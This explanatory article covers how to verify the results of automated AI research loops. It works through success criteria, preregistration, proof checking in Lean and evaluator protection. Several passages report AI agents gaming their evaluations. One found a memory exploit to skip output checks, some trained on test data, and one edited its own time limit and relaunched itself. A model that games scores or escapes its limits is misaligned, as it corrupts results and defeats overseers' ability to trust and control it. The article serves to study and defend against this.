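# Verifying the results of automated research loops

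## What an automated research loop does and what has to be checked

In an automated research loop, AI agents repeatedly propose an experiment, write the code for it, run it, evaluate the result and use that result to choose the next experiment. An agent here is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that can edit files and run commands on a computer. The best-known loops do machine learning research, where an experiment means training a model with some change to its design or training method and checking whether it improves.

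Researchers at Google, Microsoft and other AI laboratories have for years used AutoML (automated machine learning), in which a program searches for good model designs and settings. When a research loop run by a language model drew wide attention in March 2026, some critics said that it did little more than rediscover part of AutoML. Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *The Karpathy Loop*, explains that AutoML systems tend to choose their next trial by random variation or evolutionary algorithms, whereas a language model can read research papers, form a hypothesis and write new code to test it. A list of settings completely describes the experiment when a program only picks settings from a menu, but when an agent can rewrite the training program, whoever checks the results has to read that program to find out what the experiment was.

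A loop may also produce many experiments to read. Kahn describes a two-day run in which an agent completed 700. Spending ten minutes on each would take a person about three working weeks. In practice, whoever runs a loop relies on the agent's own reports for most of what happened, and has to know how those reports can be wrong.

### One turn of the cycle

The 700 experiments came from *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a deliberately small loop by Andrej Karpathy, an independent AI researcher. In it, an agent tries to improve a small language model on a single graphics processor. The agent edits train.py, which contains the model, the training procedure and the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the model's internal weights), and may change anything in that file. It is instructed not to change prepare.py, which contains the data preparation, the fixed constants and the evaluation code. A human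 writes and revises program.md, which contains the agent's plain-language instructions.

Each turn of the loop begins with the proposer, usually a language model, which takes the instructions, the current training file and the record of earlier experiments and suggests a change. For example, it might suggest a smaller batch (the amount of text the model being trained processes between weight updates). The proposer works from the incumbent, the best version accepted so far, and the change it suggests is called the challenger.

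Next the agent implements the idea by editing train.py. Karpathy restricts it to this one file so that a person can still review the edits.

Then the agent runs the file, which trains a model on the training text or stops with an error message. Every training run lasts five minutes, not counting start-up and compilation, which allows about 12 experiments an hour and 100 in a night. The fixed time lets the agent compare very different changes on equal terms. A bigger model, for example, may learn more from each passage, but it gets through fewer passages in five minutes, so it scores better only if the extra learning outweighs the lost passages. The fixed time also makes the results depend on the machine, so people with different processors cannot compare scores.

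Evaluation turns the trained model into a score. The model and a stretch of text on which it did not train go in, and a single number comes out, the validation bits per byte. If the text is *B* bytes long, and the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the *i*-th piece of it after seeing the pieces before, then

bits per byte = −(1/*B*) · Σ log₂ *pᵢ*

A lower score is better. A score of 1 means the model's predictions would let someone compress the text to an eighth of its size, since a byte has eight bits. Dividing by bytes keeps the comparison fair when a challenger changes the vocabulary, the set of pieces the model splits text into. The evaluator is the code, data and procedure that produce the score.

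The last step is learning, which follows a simple rule in autoresearch. If the new score is lower than the incumbent's, the agent keeps the change and the challenger becomes the new incumbent, which is called adoption. Otherwise, the agent discards the change. Either way, the log records the experiment, and the proposer can use that record next time. Over the two days Kahn describes, the agent found 20 changes that improved training, or about 3 for every 100 tries. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster.

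In autoresearch, a person chooses the question and the scoring metric. The AI Scientist, a system by the Japanese company Sakana AI and university partners, automates more of the process. Given a broad research direction, it builds up an archive of ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments, plots and analyses the data, writes a complete manuscript and reviews it. The first version, from 2024, started from a small working program that people had supplied for each topic. A later version writes its own code from the start and explores variants of an experiment as a branching tree, continuing from the better branches. Sakana AI announced in 2026 that the journal Nature had published a paper on the work, which includes a generated manuscript that passed peer review at a workshop. Sakana AI also discloses that the system has sometimes modified and launched its own execution script.

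The AI Scientist follows the same five steps, but its proposing step produces a research question and its learning step produces a paper. An entry in the autoresearch log records little more than an edit and a score. A paper also describes the method in words and explains why it worked, and either can be wrong even if the experiment ran correctly.

### Five claims in one result

Take an invented entry from a loop of Karpathy's kind: "Capping the size of every weight update lowered validation bits per byte from 0.982 to 0.977. The cap helps because it stops rare, very large updates from wiping out earlier learning." Anyone who believes this entry, and means to use the cap, believes five separate things:

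1. The number came from a real run.
2. The code does what the text says.
3. The difference is not chance.
4. The difference holds on other data and at other scales.
5. The interpretation follows.

Any one of them can be false while the other four are true.

The logged score may not come from a run of the experiment it describes. Suppose that training crashed after two minutes and the agent logged a score from some other experiment. That score would not be a measurement of the cap, even if the cap is a good idea, is coded correctly, and might score close to 0.977 when someone runs the file. In autoresearch, the training file calls the evaluation code and prints the score. That is the only file the agent is free to rewrite, so the agent can change the line that reports the score. Outsiders often can't check whether a reported score came from the run it describes. Kahn notes that Tobias Lütke,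 the chief executive of Shopify, reported a 19% gain from 37 overnight experiments on internal company data. Nobody without that data can rerun them.

The text can misdescribe the code even when the score is genuine. The entry says "every weight update" is capped, but suppose a bug leaves half of the model's layers without a cap. The score is about the same in repeat runs and on other data, and very large updates in the capped layers were in fact the problem. But a colleague who follows the text and caps all the layers is using a method that nobody has tested.

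It is also possible that the run is real and the code is right, but 0.977 was luck. A program that trains a model uses random numbers to set the model's starting weights and often to order the text. A random seed is the number that sets off this sequence, and two runs that differ only in their seed end with slightly different scores. Averaged over ten seeds, the cap may make no difference to this small model. It could still help larger models for the reason given in the entry, if very large updates occur more often there. That combination is a bit contrived, since the broader claims are usually wrong too when a result is due to chance, but a proposed mechanism can be real even if the experiment that seemed to reveal it did not.

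The baseline is the version that a change has to beat, here the incumbent. The null hypothesis is that the change makes no difference, so baseline and challenger runs come from the same distribution. To judge whether a result could be luck, statisticians calculate a p-value, which is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as favourable to the challenger as the one observed. Suppose someone trains each version three times and the three capped runs take the top three places. Under the null hypothesis, all 20 ways to choose three places out of six are equally likely, and only one gives the capped runs the top three, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. This is not the probability that the cap is useless, which also depends on how promising the cap looked before anyone tried it. With one run of each version, which is all the keep-or-discard rule in autoresearch requires,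 the p-value for a win is 1/2, because a useless change would beat a fresh run of the baseline half the time.

A difference that holds up across any number of seeds may still appear only under the conditions tested. For example, very large updates might do their damage in the first few minutes, and a model that trains for a whole day might repair it anyway. The cap would then help in a five-minute run, for the stated reason, but not in a much longer one. Or it might help on web pages but not on program code. A model can also score well on its training text by memorising it, and machine-learning researchers guard against this, the crudest failure of this sort, by testing on held-out data, which the model has not trained on. The validation text in autoresearch is held out in this sense. But the agent sees the validation score after each run and uses it to choose the next edit, so over hundreds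 of experiments the edits can come to suit the peculiarities of that text. Data whose scores the proposer is free to see and use is called development data, and a good score on it is weaker evidence than a good score on text that played no part in the search. Karpathy's trial on a larger model tested the broader claim, but only for model size, and he tried the 20 changes together, so some of them may have contributed nothing.

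The explanation for a gain can be wrong even when the gain is real, repeatable and general. A cap on large updates also makes the average update a little smaller. Suppose someone removes the cap, lowers the learning rate (the setting that scales all updates) by a tenth, and gets 0.977 again. Suppose also that the records of the original runs contain no unusually large updates. Then the cap did not help by limiting rare large updates, and people who rely on that explanation will try to fix a problem their models don't have.

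### Checks from strongest to weakest

Some checks rule out much more than others. The strongest is a proof checker, a program that confirms that each step of a proof written in a formal language follows by the rules of logic. If the proof passes, the proven statement holds in every case it covers, even if there are infinitely many.

The next check is an executable test, in which someone runs a program and compares its output with the right answer. For example, they could test an agent's new sorting routine on a thousand unsorted lists. Passing would not prove that the routine works on other lists, and an agent that has seen the test lists could write code that handles only those.

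Physical measurement is an even weaker check, because the instrument and the surroundings affect the reading. For example, the measured yield of a chemical reaction depends partly on the purity of the ingredients and the drift of the instrument. Repeating the measurement may take days and use up material, whereas repeating a software test takes very little time or material.

Opinion comes last. A human expert can judge things that no program can test, such as whether an explanation makes sense or whether the question was worth asking, but experts overlook errors, and fluent writing sways them. A language model's opinion is cheaper and quicker, which lets The AI Scientist review its own papers. It is weakest when the reviewer is the model that did the work or a closely related one, since the two are likely to miss the same mistakes.

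A training experiment does not fit neatly into this order. It runs on a computer, like an executable test, but its score varies with the seed and the processor, which makes it more like a laboratory reading. The stronger checks also apply to fewer kinds of question. A proof checker cannot test the claim "the cap helps because it stops rare, very large updates". A control experiment, like the one with the lower learning rate, can test part of it, but a person still has to judge whether the control was fair.

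### What a proof checker settles in mathematics

The strongest check is most often available in mathematics, where a program can check proofs written in a language such as Lean. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and released a collection of new results by an unreleased model. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, reports that the collection held 722 papers and that about 45% came with some Lean code. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. They wrote, four days after the release, that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For results without Lean proofs, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized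 results could have issues."

OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. We would expect this if formal checking catches mistakes, but it is weak evidence by itself because a single sign error accounts for all three withdrawals, and more than half of all the papers had no Lean code.

For a theorem with a Lean proof, most of the five claims need no separate argument. Anyone with a big enough computer can run the checker again, a logical deduction doesn't depend on luck, and the theorem holds for every case it names. The claim that the code does what the text says still needs checking, because the checker certifies only the formal statement, not its match with the English one. Xena gives an example in two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n*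 is 3 or more. The Lean version is about natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement still compiles, just as the training file with half its caps missing would run without an error. No proof of a false statement would compile, so this mistake would be noticed. But if a misstatement happened to be true and easier to prove than the real theorem, its proof would compile and the checker would not reveal the mistake.

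Sometimes the formal statement is plainly a different theorem. Of 290 results in the collection with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code does not establish the conjecture. OpenAI supplied the code to go with the paper and never claimed that the code proved the conjecture. In other cases, comparing the formal statement with the intended theorem takes substantial work. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which has one of the longest proofs in mathematics, and the formal statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions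 carefully, and thought the best evidence for them was that the proof went through.

The gap between OpenAI's preprint on matrix multiplication and its formal version is subtler. The preprint, posted in November 2026, has as its main theorem that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, and it came with a Lean proof of that value. The exponent is the smallest power *ω* such that roughly *n^ω* arithmetic operations suffice to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers. The school method takes about *n*³, and many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, compared the preprint with the Lean statement. The preprint allows methods that use division. Besides the exponent, it states that for every *n* from 2 upwards, a method needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is 15,812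 for 100-by-100 tables. The Lean statement gives only the exponent, and it allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

Leaving out division does little harm to the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that over infinite fields (number systems such as the fractions) one can remove divisions without changing it. But the Lean theorem does not establish the preprint's bound for each size. The exponent does not depend on constant factors, so the theorem would still be true if the preprint were wrong about the "divided by 2".

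The checker itself could also be faulty. Xena mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, which is a bug that could let a false proof through. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) addresses this risk for the matrix result. The auditors rebuilt the proof from source, about 258,000 lines, and ran it through two separately written checkers, one in C++ and one in Rust. Both accepted it, with no gaps and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Their agreement makes a checker bug an unlikely explanation for the exponent of 9/4, but it is not evidence for the figure of 15,812, which appears in no formal statement.

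## Setting the success criterion before the experiment runs

A Lean file has to contain an exact statement before the checker can accept a proof of it, but a training experiment can run without an exact success criterion. An agent can set out to "see whether capping the updates helps", train a few models, look at the scores and only then decide what "helps" means. The agent can do this without being dishonest, since a long enough log will usually contain some comparison that favours the change.

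The success criterion is the metric, data, baseline and threshold that determine whether an experiment succeeded. Writing it down before the runs start, along with a few details of how they will go, makes it possible for the experiment to fail.

### A specification for one small experiment

Here is one possible specification for a proper test of the invented log entry's claim that capping weight updates helps by stopping rare, very large ones.

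| Item | What the specification fixes |
|---|---|
| Question | Does a cap on the size of every weight update, in all layers, improve the small model after five minutes of training on one named type of processor? |
| Metric | Bits per byte of the model at the end of training, computed with the existing evaluation code |
| Data split | The agent trains on the training text and tunes on the development text. A third portion of text, sharing no documents with the other two, is the protected evaluation set. Each final model gets one score on it. |
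| Baseline and tuning budget | The baseline is the incumbent, without the cap. Each version gets 12 tuning runs: the baseline to choose a learning rate, the capped version to choose a learning rate and a cap size. |
| Practical margin | 0.003 bits per byte |
| Seeds | Ten for each version, numbered 101 to 110, with no use of these seeds in tuning |
| Stopping rule | All 20 final runs finish before anyone sees a protected score, and nobody adds runs afterwards. A crashed run restarts once with the same seed. A second crash ends the experiment without a success. |
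| Result against the hypothesis | An average gain below 0.003 counts against the cap. If no update in the uncapped runs exceeds ten times the median size, that counts against the explanation. |

The protected evaluation set is data that the proposer never sees, used only to decide whether a result counts. The practical margin is the smallest improvement worth accepting. Someone has to choose it by judgment because it can't be derived from statistics. Here, someone judged that a gain under 0.003 would not justify maintaining one more setting.

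The cap succeeds if its average gain over the ten seeds is at least 0.003 and the p-value is below 0.05. If the gain is at least 0.003 but the p-value is 0.05 or higher, the agent has to report the experiment as inconclusive. Tuning takes 24 runs and the final comparison takes 20, so the whole test needs 3 hours and 40 minutes of training.

### How an agent can succeed at something easier

Take away any one of these items, and the agent can complete an easier task and still report a success.

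Without a fixed question, an agent testing whether a cap improves a model might instead report that a smaller batch lowers the score, or that capped runs crash less often. Either finding could be useful, but neither would show whether the cap improves the model. *ResearchLoop* (Xia and Wang, 2026) describes agents drifting in this way, doing work that looks sensible at each step but no longer answers the research question.

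If the criterion doesn't fix the metric in advance, the agent can score the capped model every ten seconds during training and compare its lowest score with the baseline's final one. If it doesn't fix the data split, the agent can pick the cap size that scores best on the development text and report that same score as the result.

An unequal tuning budget is harder to spot. Suppose the agent tries 12 settings for the capped version and leaves the baseline as it was. Some of the reported gain may come from a better learning rate, which would have helped the baseline just as much. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, lists weak baselines and results picked from many attempts among the reasons a generated paper may not contain a discovery.

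The number of seeds matters because it affects how much luck can change the result. Suppose that scores vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 0.002. An agent that runs a useless cap on ten seeds and reports the best one will, on average, show a gain of about 0.003 over the baseline's average, which is just enough to reach the margin. Without a margin, the agent could instead run 200 seeds of each version, which would usually make a gain of 0.0005 statistically significant, and report an improvement too small for anyone to want.

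With no stopping rule, the agent can recalculate the p-value after every new pair of runs and stop the first time it falls below 0.05. Given enough runs, that will happen by chance even if the cap is useless.

The last item in the table is the one people most often leave out, I suspect because it feels redundant.

But if the average gain is 0.0004, an agent can still write that the cap "shows promise and may matter more at larger scale". That could be true, but the same sentence would fit almost any result.

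Outsiders often can't tell which of these things happened. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems and found released code for 83% of them, but released seeds or execution traces (records of what the system did) for only 38%. A reader who has only the code can study the final script but can't tell how many runs came before the one in the paper.

### Registering the plan

This problem arose in psychology long before it arose in research with language models. A 2015 project repeated published psychology experiments. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and their effects were about half as large as the originals. One response was preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect data.

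*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for people who run behavioural experiments on AI agents, such as tests of how a model negotiates. Most of it also applies to agents that run their own research, because in both cases another attempt is easy to run and doesn't show up in the final paper. To show how much design choices can change a result, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull a later estimate towards it. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, which varied the model, the prompt, the handling of outliers and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction.

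Under the template, researchers record the exact model version, the full prompts, the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it. They also say which responses they will exclude, confirm that data collection has not begun, and disclose their pilot work. Researchers who tried fifteen prompts before registering one have done nothing wrong, but readers should know, because they may have chosen that prompt for giving the expected answer. For the cap, researchers would similarly disclose how many other changes the loop had tried before this one looked good.

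Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who doubted that preregistration has much benefit "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, because cost no longer discourages people from searching until something works. This argument seems right, and it applies even more to a loop that runs a hundred experiments in a night.

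A harder problem is that people can explore first and register only the version that worked. Vaccaro concedes that a dishonest researcher can lie about pilot work. In a research loop, however, software starts every run, so the builder can have it save a time-stamped specification and a log of all earlier runs to a place the agent cannot write to. Nobody then has to rely on the agent's account of its pilot work.

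As evidence that preregistration helps, Vaccaro cites findings that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. Less selective reporting could explain this difference, but so could more careful researchers choosing to preregister. The studies were also run by people, so the findings may not apply to automated research loops.

Xia and Wang build a similar commitment into the loop. Their system, ResearchLoop, keeps a project's rules and records in files outside the agents. A task contract ties each piece of an agent's work to a research question and lists the files the agent may change, the outputs it must produce, and the claims it may not make. A contract for the cap experiment might allow edits to train.py only, require 20 run logs, and forbid any claim about larger models. If outputs are missing, the system records an obstacle and keeps the claim blocked.

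A claim enters the paper only if it passes a gate, which is a list of required evidence that a program checks. A person writes the list or the protocol specifies it. Xia and Wang keep the gate and the record of each claim's status outside the agent, because an agent that writes both the claim and the record can rewrite the record to suit the claim. However, the gate checks only for the evidence on its list. If the list asks for 20 run logs and does not mention tuning, 20 logs from a comparison with an untuned baseline will pass.

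### Separating the steering signal from the verdict

Even when a contract fixes what counts as success, a loop may use the same score to choose which change to build on and to show that the change worked, as autoresearch does. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single score should do both. A loop needs a steering signal, an easily obtained measurement that guides the choice of the next experiment. It also needs a verdict, the decision that a result counts as established, which must rest on evidence that the search did not optimise.

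The idea comes from fuzz testing, which finds bugs by running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. Hardly any input makes the program crash, so crashes alone give almost no guidance. Modern fuzzers also record which parts of the program each input reached (its coverage) and spend more effort on inputs that reached something new. Coverage guides the search, but reaching new code is not the same as finding a bug, so a separate check has to detect a crash or some other fault.

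Research has no ready-made equivalent of coverage. He and colleagues set three requirements for one:

1. It must be cheap and informative on each candidate. "No discovery yet" is true of nearly every experiment and gives the agent nothing to work with.
2. It must be correlated with real progress. An experiment that decides between two hypotheses should score well, and a surprising result that settles nothing should score badly.
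3. It must be robust under optimisation, so that an agent pursuing a high reading doesn't end up with only the reading. Researchers who rewarded agents for encountering things they could not predict found that the agents could fixate on a "noisy television", which is unpredictable forever and teaches nothing.

Possible signals include how badly the current theory fits the data, how much repeated runs disagree, and how new a result is compared with earlier work. He and colleagues leave open which of these, if any, meets all three requirements. Even coverage meets the second requirement only roughly. It correlates with finding bugs across many programs, but the fuzzer with the most coverage does not always find the most bugs.

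A separate verdict is easier to justify. He and colleagues cite an analysis of agents on MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions. The agents search using validation scores and submit the candidate that scored best. Choosing each agent's candidate by its score on the hidden test instead would have raised the share of competitions with a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gap is luck, since choosing by test score also favors candidates that happened to suit the test. But the gap does show that the candidate with the best validation score is often not the best one.

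He and colleagues predict that, for the same set of candidates, reporting a protected verdict will produce fewer false discoveries than reporting the score the search optimised. They propose a controlled test of this but have not run it. The protection gradually weakens if the loop gets detailed results after every check, so in their design the validator returns only a broad verdict, with no score.

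### The DiscoverPhysics experiment

He and colleagues tried out the steering half of their proposal on DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark of simulated worlds whose physical laws an agent has to work out. In each round, the agent designs an experiment, receives noisy measurements of how things moved, and fits candidate laws. At the end, it submits one law as code and an explanation of the mechanism. The benchmark tests the law on held-out cases and grades the explanation, and the agent sees neither result while it works.

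They first replayed 31 archived runs from agents built on three leading models and found two kinds of failure. In one run, the agent submitted a law that missed its own data by 3.7 standard deviations. In another, the agent's law matched every held-out trajectory to within the noise but had the wrong force, because the agent had experimented only under mild conditions, where the wrong law and the right one give the same motion.

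He and colleagues gave the agent two readings after each experiment. "Surprise" measured how far the current law was from the data collected so far, in units of the noise. The "envelope" listed the range of values the agent had tried for each experimental setting. The agent had to acknowledge both in a sentence before its next action. Earlier, they had put the same readings at the top of the prompt, and the agent did not mention them for an entire run.

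They then compared two runs, one with the readings and one without, in a world with three hidden kinds of particle. The agent fitted twelve successive laws in each run.

| | Without the readings | With the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Final fit to the agent's own data | Never within 20 times the noise floor | About twice the noise floor |
| Law submitted | Wrong form of field | Three kinds of particle, in the ratio 1 : 3 : −2 |
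| Explanation score (0.75 needed) | 0.4 | 1.0 |

With the readings, the agent at first got stuck at the same poor fit. In round four it noted that the misfit was far larger than the noise, and decided to stop collecting more of the same data and test whether the particles were of different kinds. Its final error on the held-out trajectories was 90 times smaller than in the other run.

The experiment consisted of two runs in one world, and He and colleagues call it "an existence proof, not an evaluation". An agent can behave differently from one run to the next, so it might have found the three kinds of particle anyway. The sentence it had to write may also have mattered as much as the readings. Both runs faced the same protected verdict, so comparing them can't show whether separating the verdict reduces false discoveries.

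Setting a criterion early doesn't help much if the criterion measures the wrong thing. In the run without the readings, trajectory error was low enough to pass the benchmark's threshold, and only the explanation score showed that the law was wrong. Anyone who had set trajectory error as the sole criterion would have accepted the run.

### Research with no agreed metric

For some research, nobody knows what to measure. No metric like bits per byte exists for whether a research direction is promising or an explanation is illuminating. The evaluation nonprofit METR addressed this difficulty in its November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff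 considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, where models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". But these ratings are expert opinions on a coarse scale, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish.

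Letting the agent choose its own measure of success is risky. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task and saw it choose poorly which metrics of success to focus on. That was one task, and Anthropic has since released a stronger model, Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step" above an earlier model, but limited that finding to verifiable tasks. For now, a person should choose or at least approve the criterion in open-ended work.

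One option is a rubric, a list of narrower questions that graders answer separately. Suppose an agent has to explain why some training runs suddenly get worse halfway through. Before it starts, someone could write down three conditions for success:

- The explanation correctly predicts, for at least eight of ten new settings, whether the problem will appear.
- The agent has run an experiment that separates its explanation from a named rival.
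- A colleague can find the run behind every factual statement.

Unlike counting correct predictions, checking the other conditions requires judgement. But it is easier to agree on whether an experiment distinguishes between two explanations than on whether an explanation is good.

If a language model does the grading, its instructions are part of the criterion. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers fix the grading prompt and model version in advance, and say what they will do when graders disagree or refuse to answer. Otherwise an agent could try several graders and keep the one that gives the highest scores. Vaccaro and colleagues cite studies in which language models favoured their own writing, changed their rankings when the order of the entries changed, and responded to instructions hidden in the papers under review. Shuffling the entries and using a grader from a different developer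 should reduce some of these problems.

An agent that can read the rubric may write to satisfy each line, but without the rubric it may waste its run on the wrong problem. A reasonable compromise is to give the agent the question and keep the exact grading conditions in a dated file that it cannot open.

Researchers can also fix the criteria in stages. Vaccaro's template lets them register rules for adapting a study. For example, they might commit to giving the model 500 more tokens (pieces of text) of context if accuracy in a pilot is below 20%, and to switching to harder questions from a backup set if it is above 90%. The design can change only in ways chosen before the results came in. In research without a metric, an opening stage might allow 50 runs of free exploration, only to find an explanation that predicts something measurable. If the agent finds one, someone writes a full specification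 and the prediction gets a proper test. If it doesn't, the project stops or a person rethinks the question.

### Leaving room for surprises

Fixing criteria early could suppress unexpected discoveries. Vaccaro takes this objection seriously, since some important findings about AI models came from behaviour noticed during unplanned exploration. An agent that works strictly to a specification might never look at anything outside it.

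Vaccaro answers that preregistration does not forbid exploration. Researchers can report unexpected findings if they label them exploratory, and can then test them in a new registered study. A surprising result that holds up in that study is far more believable than one presented as if the researchers had expected it all along.

This answer works well where new tests are quick to run, as they are for small training runs. It works less well in a laboratory, where a follow-up may take months and a promising observation might never get one. Someone also still has to decide what to follow up. He and colleagues limit their proposal to searches within a declared problem, so it does not cover an agent that changes what counts as a discovery. If a surprise changes the question, the old criterion can't be used to judge it, and someone has to write a new one.

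Suppose the cap fails its test, with an average gain of only 0.001, but the agent notices that capped models did 0.02 better on the program code in the protected text. The agent should report this and label it exploratory, because with a dozen kinds of text, one could easily stand out by chance. The new specification would make program code the subject of the test from the start. It would require ten new seeds for each version, and the models would be tested on code that neither the agent nor the earlier test had used. With the same settings, the 20 runs would take 100 minutes.

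## Keeping the agent from influencing its own score

A specification can fix which number decides the outcome, but an agent may still find a way to improve that number without improving the model. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, the new test of the cap on program code would be useless if the agent could edit the code that computes bits per byte or train on the text held back for the test.

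An agent can influence its own score without intending to deceive. Suppose the evaluator crashes on very long passages, and the agent fixes the crash by skipping them. If long passages are harder to predict, the score improves, and the keep-or-discard rule retains the fix along with whatever change the agent was testing.

### Why a search finds flaws in the evaluator

A loop keeps any change that improves the score, whatever the reason. Suppose one edit in 200 happens to exploit a flaw in the evaluator. Over 700 experiments, the number in the run Kahn describes, the chance of at least one such edit is 1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰, or about 97%. The loop is also likely to keep such an edit. Real improvements to a well-tuned model are small, and they get smaller as the loop finds the easy ones, but an exploit such as skipping the hardest tenth of the evaluation text helps as much late in the run as early on.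 Exploits therefore make up a larger share of the changes a loop adopts than of the changes it tries.

The problem of agents influencing their own scores is much older than language models. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 anecdotes of surprising AI behaviour, most of them first-hand, and argue that the same optimisation produces both new discoveries and exploits. In one of their illustrations, a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimise visible clutter could do so by hiding things in the wrong cabinets.

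Language models can come across a flaw in a new way, by reading the files. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) covers agents that discover an exploitable parser, metadata file or benchmark script through normal exploration while working on the task. An agent has good reason to open the scoring script, if only to find out the required format.

An agent can also pick edits that happen to suit a reused test text. This is a separate problem, because the agent has followed the rules and the scores are genuine.

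### Five things an agent can affect

| What the agent affects | How the score improves without a better result | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring code | An edit disables a check or prints a different number | Score with a clean copy that the agent cannot change |
| Labels (the right answers) | The model trains on the test answers, or the agent works them out from its scores | Keep the answers on another machine and return little detail |
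| Time or compute limit | The challenger trains for longer than the incumbent did | Enforce the limit from outside the agent's files |
| Baseline | The comparison uses an outdated record or a badly tuned rival | Have someone other than the proposer look up and rerun the baseline |
| Choice of test cases | The agent reports only the examples or seeds that went well | Fix the list in advance and count a missing answer as wrong |

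A well-known flaw in scoring code came to light in February 2025. Sakana AI had announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. The company reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than the standard ones in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), an outside user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had cheated. Sakana AI then confirmed, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. In a number of cases this let it avoid the check for correct output, so a kernel could get a high speed score without computing the right answer.

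*The AI Scientist* (2024) had already reported that when experiments ran too long, the company's system sometimes edited the code to extend the time limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of processes grew until a person stepped in. In a third, it saved a copy of the model after every update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Only the longer time limit could have made a result look better. The other two incidents look like ordinary programming mistakes that a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can do, would have contained. A later paper on the system, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), describes the same incidents and says that the current version still has minimal direct sandboxing.

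A hard ceiling on running time would have stopped the edits to the time limit from working. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a system for research with human participants in which the coding agent sets its own timeout, but only up to a ceiling it cannot raise. This lets slow analyses finish without giving any experiment unlimited time.

A baseline can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. In October 2026, the builders of a research agent called Infinity Machine told it to find an open problem with an exactly checkable record and beat it. The agent chose the problem of finding the largest possible code, a set of words that stay distinguishable after errors. It took 215 words as the record from a paper published that year, but *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports that a public leaderboard already listed codes of 216 to 223 words. A separate auditing step downloaded and verified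 the 223-word code, and the step that had set the task raised the record to 223. The search then failed to find a code with 224 words. Without the audit, the agent could have rediscovered a public code and reported it as a new record.

Labels are hardest to protect when the test is public. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent ten hours, one GPU and internet access to improve a small model's score on a named benchmark. The rules forbid training on the test data or submitting a different model. In preliminary experiments for *BAITBENCH* (2026), researchers removed the explicit prohibitions, and some agents trained on the test set. Another agent inspected the test set and changed its training data to match it. The researchers suspect that agents read the shorter instructions as permission to do anything that raised accuracy, which is a fair reading of a badly written task but still makes the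 resulting score useless.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong study

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), a study in which a research loop far outscored people and also hacked its evaluation in several ways. The loop's AI agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Some of its labels are wrong, and the aim is for the strong model to learn the task without copying the mistakes.

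The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (achieved score − weak-teacher score) / (ceiling − weak-teacher score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of test questions right and the ceiling is 80%. If the strong model gets 75% after learning from the teacher, its PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, 1 means it did as well as with correct labels, and a negative value means it did worse than its teacher.

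The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The teacher had half a billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) and the student had four billion. Both were small enough that a training run took less than two hours. First, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a best PGR of 0.23.

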